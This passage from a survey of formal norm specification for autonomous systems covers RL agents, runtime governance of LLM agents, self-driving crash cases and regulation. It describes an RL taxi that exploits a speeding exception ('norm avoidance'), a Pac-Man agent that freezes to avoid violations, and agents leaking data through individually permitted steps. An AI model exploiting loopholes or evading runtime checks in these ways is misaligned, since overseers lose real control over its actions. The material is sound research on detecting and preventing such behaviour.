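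In a larger maze with two ghosts, the agent without norms ate 1.67 ghosts per game. The monitor reduced this to 0.043, penalties to 0.034, and both together to 0.021. The monitor acts too late when Pac-Man is already trapped between two edible ghosts. Giving penalties strict priority worked in the small game, but in this maze the resulting agent never left its starting position, so it broke no rule but achieved nothing.

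Neufeld also added a permission to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. The agent trained with penalties ignored it because its inputs did not distinguish the two colours. With separate inputs for each colour, it ate an average of 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game. An agent can learn a norm only if it perceives the facts the norm depends on.

The supervisor also handles fallback duties poorly. Suppose the agent ought to do *a* and, failing that, ought to do *b* instead of *c*. Since the agent can take only one action at a time, the duty to do *a* makes both *b* and *c* forbidden. The supervisor gives them the same penalty, so the agent has no reason to learn the fallback.

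### Debating the exceptions

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) replaces the single set of norms with arguments from several stakeholders. Suppose a rule forbids stopping on the road. A taxi company argues that the vehicle is a taxi, which defeats the rule. Law enforcement argues that there is parking nearby, which defeats the company's argument and so restores the rule. A program called the judge computes which arguments survive. If the rule survives and the taxi has stopped on the road, the taxi receives a violation signal of −1.

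The agent learns to minimise expected violations first and to maximise reward second. Unlike a monitor, the judge evaluates the situation an action led to, so the agent can learn from unforeseen consequences. The taxi does not need the judge after training, and the stakeholders can keep their arguments private.

Alcaraz trained a simulated taxi for two million steps on a 10-by-10 grid, with rules against speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road. The taxi scored 77 points, and the most it could earn without a violation was 79. In a variant that removed the time penalty while the taxi was empty, it earned the maximum of 140.5 without any violation. When Alcaraz allowed one violation on another map, the taxi took a short cut across the pavement.

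The taxi in the variant had no violations, but it exploited an exception to the speed limit. In the evening, a taxi with a passenger counted as late and was allowed to speed. The taxi waited for evening so that it could drive fast, instead of hurrying to its passenger. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, and a violation rate cannot detect it because the agent breaks no rule.

As a remedy, the agent also learns how likely each action is to trigger an exception. The agent is responsible for an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely, and it then avoids using that exception. For example, a tram should not linger at a stop until it is late enough to be allowed to speed. Alcaraz compared three versions of this method on six small examples. An agent that only maximised reward behaved properly in one example, and the three versions did so in four, five and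 six. Alcaraz built the examples from the definition of norm avoidance, so the result shows that the best version implements the definition, but it is little evidence that the method would find the loopholes in a real traffic code.

### Rules for language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model may send payments, install software or query databases, and engineers rarely have a usable MDP for it. They can still check each action as the agent attempts it. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticRei, a prototype that intercepts every tool call and every message to another agent. It reduces each action to who is acting, what they are doing and what is affected, and a logic engine then permits or forbids the action. If no rule permits the action, or if the check itself fails, AgenticRei blocks it.

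Common policy engines only allow or deny actions. AgenticRei also has obligations that come with a permission, dispensations that waive those obligations, and priorities between rules. In one example, a payments agent may make a large payment only if it presents an approval from the treasury, and it must then file a report within 15 days unless the recipient is exempt.

In preliminary measurements, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds. The language model has no part in the decision, so AgenticRei blocks a forbidden payment even if an attacker tricks the model into attempting it. Obligations are harder to enforce because AgenticRei can stop a payment but cannot make the agent file the report. It tracks the deadline and raises an alarm if the agent misses it. It would be safer to have ordinary software file important reports automatically.

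Checking actions one at a time also leaves a gap that stit logic would expose. A ban on exporting a dataset rules out one kind of action, but an agent might still leak the data through a series of steps that the rules permit individually. A duty to see to it that the data stay private would cover such a leak because it concerns the outcome. Joshi and colleagues mention a system called ShieldAgent, which checks an agent's whole sequence of actions against LTL constraints but does not include obligations or dispensations.

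## What a proved specification leaves open

A model checker can prove that a controller satisfies a formula, but only for a model of the car and its surroundings. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) examines what may still go wrong. It uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. It traces this gap to the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the system itself, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. The transfer matters because human drivers use judgement where a rule is incomplete, whereas a driverless car needs a specification even for situations where no completely safe action is left.

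### Words that need measurements

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas set aside the RSS rules on limited visibility and avoidable accidents as too vague, but their formula against reckless cut-ins also leaves "reckless" undefined. They limit their analysis to the logical planner, which chooses manoeuvres, and exclude the lower-level planner that carries them out. But whether a cut-in is reckless depends on distances and speeds. If an engineer programs the car to count only gaps under one metre as reckless, it can cut in two metres ahead of another car and still satisfy the formula.

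An engineer has to decide a lot to define a term like "limited visibility". The engineer could call visibility limited when a car cannot stop within the distance it can see. A car that takes one second to respond and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 22.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. Visibility of 20 metres is therefore limited at that speed, but not at 9 metres per second, from which the car can stop in about 19 metres.

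This definition does not cover a child who might step out from behind a van five metres ahead. To be sure of stopping in time, the car would have to pass the van at less than 3.5 metres per second. If it did this at every parked van, it would hold up traffic. Any workable definition therefore allows some risk, and the logic does not determine how much.

Regulators face the same problem. In May 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating 16 crashes of cars using Avride's automated driving system. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the agency thought that the cars might show "inappropriate assertiveness". In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles because the software may change lanes without yielding or keeping a safe distance. That description of the problem is more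 concrete, and an engineer could turn it into a formula once someone had specified the distance.

### When the car's statements are false

Even a precise rule for a self-driving car relies on basic statements, such as "the lane is clear", that the software must evaluate from sensor data. Burton and colleagues describe an image classifier that assigns an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the next video frame, which looks the same to a human, that probability drops to 26%, and the classifier assigns a higher one to a road sign. If the software counts anything above 50% as a pedestrian, a car that must brake for pedestrians may brake and then release the brake, satisfying the rule in both frames.

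An accident in Tempe, Arizona, shows what such errors can do. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she was crossing the road with a bicycle. The US National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, records that the automated system was driving and the road was dry and lit.

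The radar detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system first classified her as a vehicle, according to Fortune (2019). It then switched between several classifications and could not predict her path correctly. Streetsblog USA's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the system identified a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake safely.

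A proof that the car always brakes for a pedestrian in its path would not have helped Herzberg, because the system never classified her as a pedestrian. In the car's own record, the rule "if there is a pedestrian ahead, brake" would have been true throughout, because its "if" part was false.

The assumption that people cross only at crosswalks was poor. The NTSB report describes brickwork on the central reservation that looked like a path, and four signs there that prohibited crossing. The signs suggest that the city expected people to try. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. There were other weaknesses too. Uber's test set-up switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted pedestrian-avoidance system, and police determined that the human operator was watching a television show.

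A person can also give a car false information. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A driverless Waymo car stopped for such a bus and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt in a crash. A car that gives more weight to a human answer than to its own sensors needs some protection against a wrong one. Waymo could, for example, require a second confirmation before a car moves past a possible school bus.

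### What the model leaves out

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's logic has a fixed, finite set of agents, each with finitely many choices at every moment. On a real road, new agents keep arriving, and a steering wheel can turn to any angle within its range, so an engineer has to group many physical actions into one choice.

Burton and colleagues' second case study, a program called AI Clinician that recommends treatment for sepsis, shows what such grouping can hide. The program uses 48 variables to sort patients into 750 states, then chooses among 25 combinations of five dose levels for fluids and five for drugs that raise blood pressure. Except for zero, each level covers a range of doses, so a proof about a level would have to hold for every dose in the range. The program also ignores a patient's history and anything missing from the electronic record. It may recommend more fluid even when a doctor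 at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much.

Independence of agents causes a less obvious problem. A model that lists completed manoeuvres as choices violates it, because cars can block each other, and may then give a car a false duty. Suppose car A can yield or merge, while car B can leave the gap open or close it:

| | Car B leaves the gap open | Car B closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
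| Car A yields | 7 | 8 |
| Car A merges | 9 | impossible |

The empty cell contains no history, so it cannot count against merging in Horty's comparison. Merging is better than yielding if B leaves the gap open, so merging strictly dominates yielding and A ought to merge. But A and B may crash if A starts to merge while B closes the gap. If the engineer instead lists A's choice as "steer toward the gap" and gives the crash a value of 0, neither action dominates the other and A no longer has a duty to merge. A program that computes duties should therefore check for empty cells first.

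Every proof also assumes certain operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. Burton and colleagues explain that manufacturers reduce the semantic gap by restricting this domain, for example to stretches of motorway in good weather or to mapped parts of a city. This makes the car less useful, and someone still has to check that the conditions hold. Uber's software allowed automated driving only on mapped routes, but the human operator was responsible for avoiding heavy rain and snow. The Tempe crash happened on a mapped route in dry weather. Uber's restrictions covered roads, speed and weather, but not how pedestrians might behave.

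### Checking the car while it drives

A runtime monitor evaluates a formula during a drive, using the events recorded so far. It does not need a model of the controller, so engineers can use it with a neural network that is too complicated to verify.

A monitor can report a violation of "always p" as soon as p is false, but it cannot confirm the formula while the drive continues. It can confirm "eventually p" as soon as p is true, but it cannot report a violation unless the rule has a deadline. A rule without a deadline, such as "the car eventually lets someone merge", is therefore of little use to a monitor.

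Monitors can also check the assumptions behind a proof. The RSS safe distance, for example, is calculated from an assumed limit on how hard the front car brakes. If that car is driving at 20 metres per second and brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 8, it stops five metres sooner, and the rear car may hit it. A monitor can detect the hard braking and make the rear car brake at full strength at once, but the rear car still has five metres less to stop in. Monitors are better at detecting assumptions that fail gradually, such as tyres losing grip as a road gets wetter.

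A monitor that relies on the car's own perception inherits its errors. In Tempe, a monitor that used the system's classifications would have found no pedestrian to brake for. A more useful monitor would have checked whether the classifications were stable. If an object's label changes from vehicle to bicycle and back, the car has not reliably identified the object, and could slow down without working out which label is right. Burton and colleagues mention parallel sensing and plausibility checks as ways to limit reliance on machine learning, though these require more components.

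Duties are harder to monitor than events. If car A breaks its duty to yield but car B brakes just in time, a monitor that checks only for collisions reports no problem. Detecting the breach requires a model of what B could have done, and that model may be wrong. Monitoring what a car knows also requires a model that may be wrong, because knowledge depends on every situation the car can't distinguish from the actual one.

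Slower monitoring happens after the drive. The school bus in Austin had cameras on its stop arms, which recorded passing cars independently of Waymo's sensors. The school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars during the 2025 school year, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Waymo said it had completed a software update on 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents reported to NHTSA happened after that date. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. Outside records like these are good evidence that a fix has failed, but they come too late to help anyone already harmed.

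### Whose values?

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give each history a single value, which they describe as the value that all the agents assign to it. In practice, passengers, other drivers and developers may disagree about that value. In the merging example, car A has a duty to yield only if a smooth merge is worth 7 or less. Suppose A's passengers value it at 10, everyone else values it at 6, and they all agree on the other values. If the developer takes a weighted average, the duty disappears when the passengers get more than a quarter of the weight. The developer can therefore decide whether A has to yield by choosing the weights.

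Someone who ranks rules instead of assigning values still has to make the same decision. Shea-Blymyer distinguishes norms that an authority sets from those that members of a society agree on, often without stating them. A legislature can rank traffic laws, which are norms of the first kind, but nobody has the authority to decide how politely a car should merge. Burton and colleagues expect developers to keep amending specifications after deployment, partly because countries differ in what they consider safe enough.

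They also propose that designers use reflective equilibrium, a method from moral and political philosophy in which people adjust general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. This can make one group's values consistent, but another group may reach a different equilibrium. It seems best for public authorities to set the rules that protect people outside the car, since they did not choose to ride in it. Passengers could still choose the route or a gentler style of driving.

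The 2023 DEON conference on deontic logic took the limits of automated behaviour as its theme. In the preface to the proceedings, *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2023), Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues list several known obstacles to ethical machines, including rule conflicts, computation time, incompatible ethical theories and the framing problem, which is the difficulty of working out which facts matter to a decision. They add that research on machine ethics seems to have overlooked problems familiar to deontic logicians, such as the paradoxes of obligation.

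These obstacles count most against the ambition the preface criticises, to build machines that make better ethical choices than people. A car that follows fixed rules does not have to choose between ethical theories, because the people who wrote the rules have already done so. But the framing problem still applies to it. Uber's system detected Herzberg seconds before it treated her as someone about to enter its path.

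When such a car does harm, it may be unclear who is to blame, a problem Burton and colleagues call the "responsibility gap". On their account, people are morally responsible for an action only if they had relevant control over it and understood its likely consequences. A manufacturer may be unable to control or foresee what a car does in traffic. But Burton and colleagues add that negligent ignorance is no excuse. Uber's designers could have foreseen that people cross roads away from crosswalks, so the gap in that case is smaller than it looks. A formal specification can reduce it further if engineers list their assumptions in it, because investigators can then find out who accepted them.

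### What regulators require

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must maintain audited safety management systems, test their vehicles credibly, monitor them after deployment and fit them with data recorders. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption, but CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that an official told AFP he expected January 2027.

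The central requirement is a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". This standard is no more exact than "do not be reckless", so the manufacturer must propose a measurable version, which an authority or assessor then reviews.

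Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft rules, finds that they set no numerical performance requirements and mandate no particular technology. Neither this analysis nor NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a formal specification among the draft's requirements. A manufacturer could use a proof as evidence in its safety case, but could also rely on tests and simulations.

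Formal logic would still help interpret the rules. Sidley quotes a provision under which the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Like the RSS rule against hitting someone from behind, this has a weak reading that allows tailgating and a strict reading that a car may be unable to satisfy on a busy road. A regulator who wants something in between, such as RSS's safe distance, has to specify it.

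National and regional rules differ in who checks the vehicle:

- In the European Union, authorities must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the procedures and technical specifications for approving fully automated vehicles.
- The United Kingdom supported the UN rules. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same standard, that of "careful and competent human drivers".
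- In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. As of March 2026, according to Sidley, there was no federal regulation specifically for automated driving, although a bill in Congress would expand NHTSA's authority.

American law requires federal vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective. A standard like that for driving behaviour would be much easier to formalise than the UN's careful-driver standard. For now, NHTSA deals with bad driving by autonomous vehicles mainly through investigations and recalls, as with Waymo and Avride.

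None of the applications of stit, epistemic or deontic logic described so far has been documented in a commercially deployed vehicle or robot. The closest documented case is nuTonomy's use of rulebooks on its self-driving cars, but rulebooks have no operators for what an agent knows or can guarantee.
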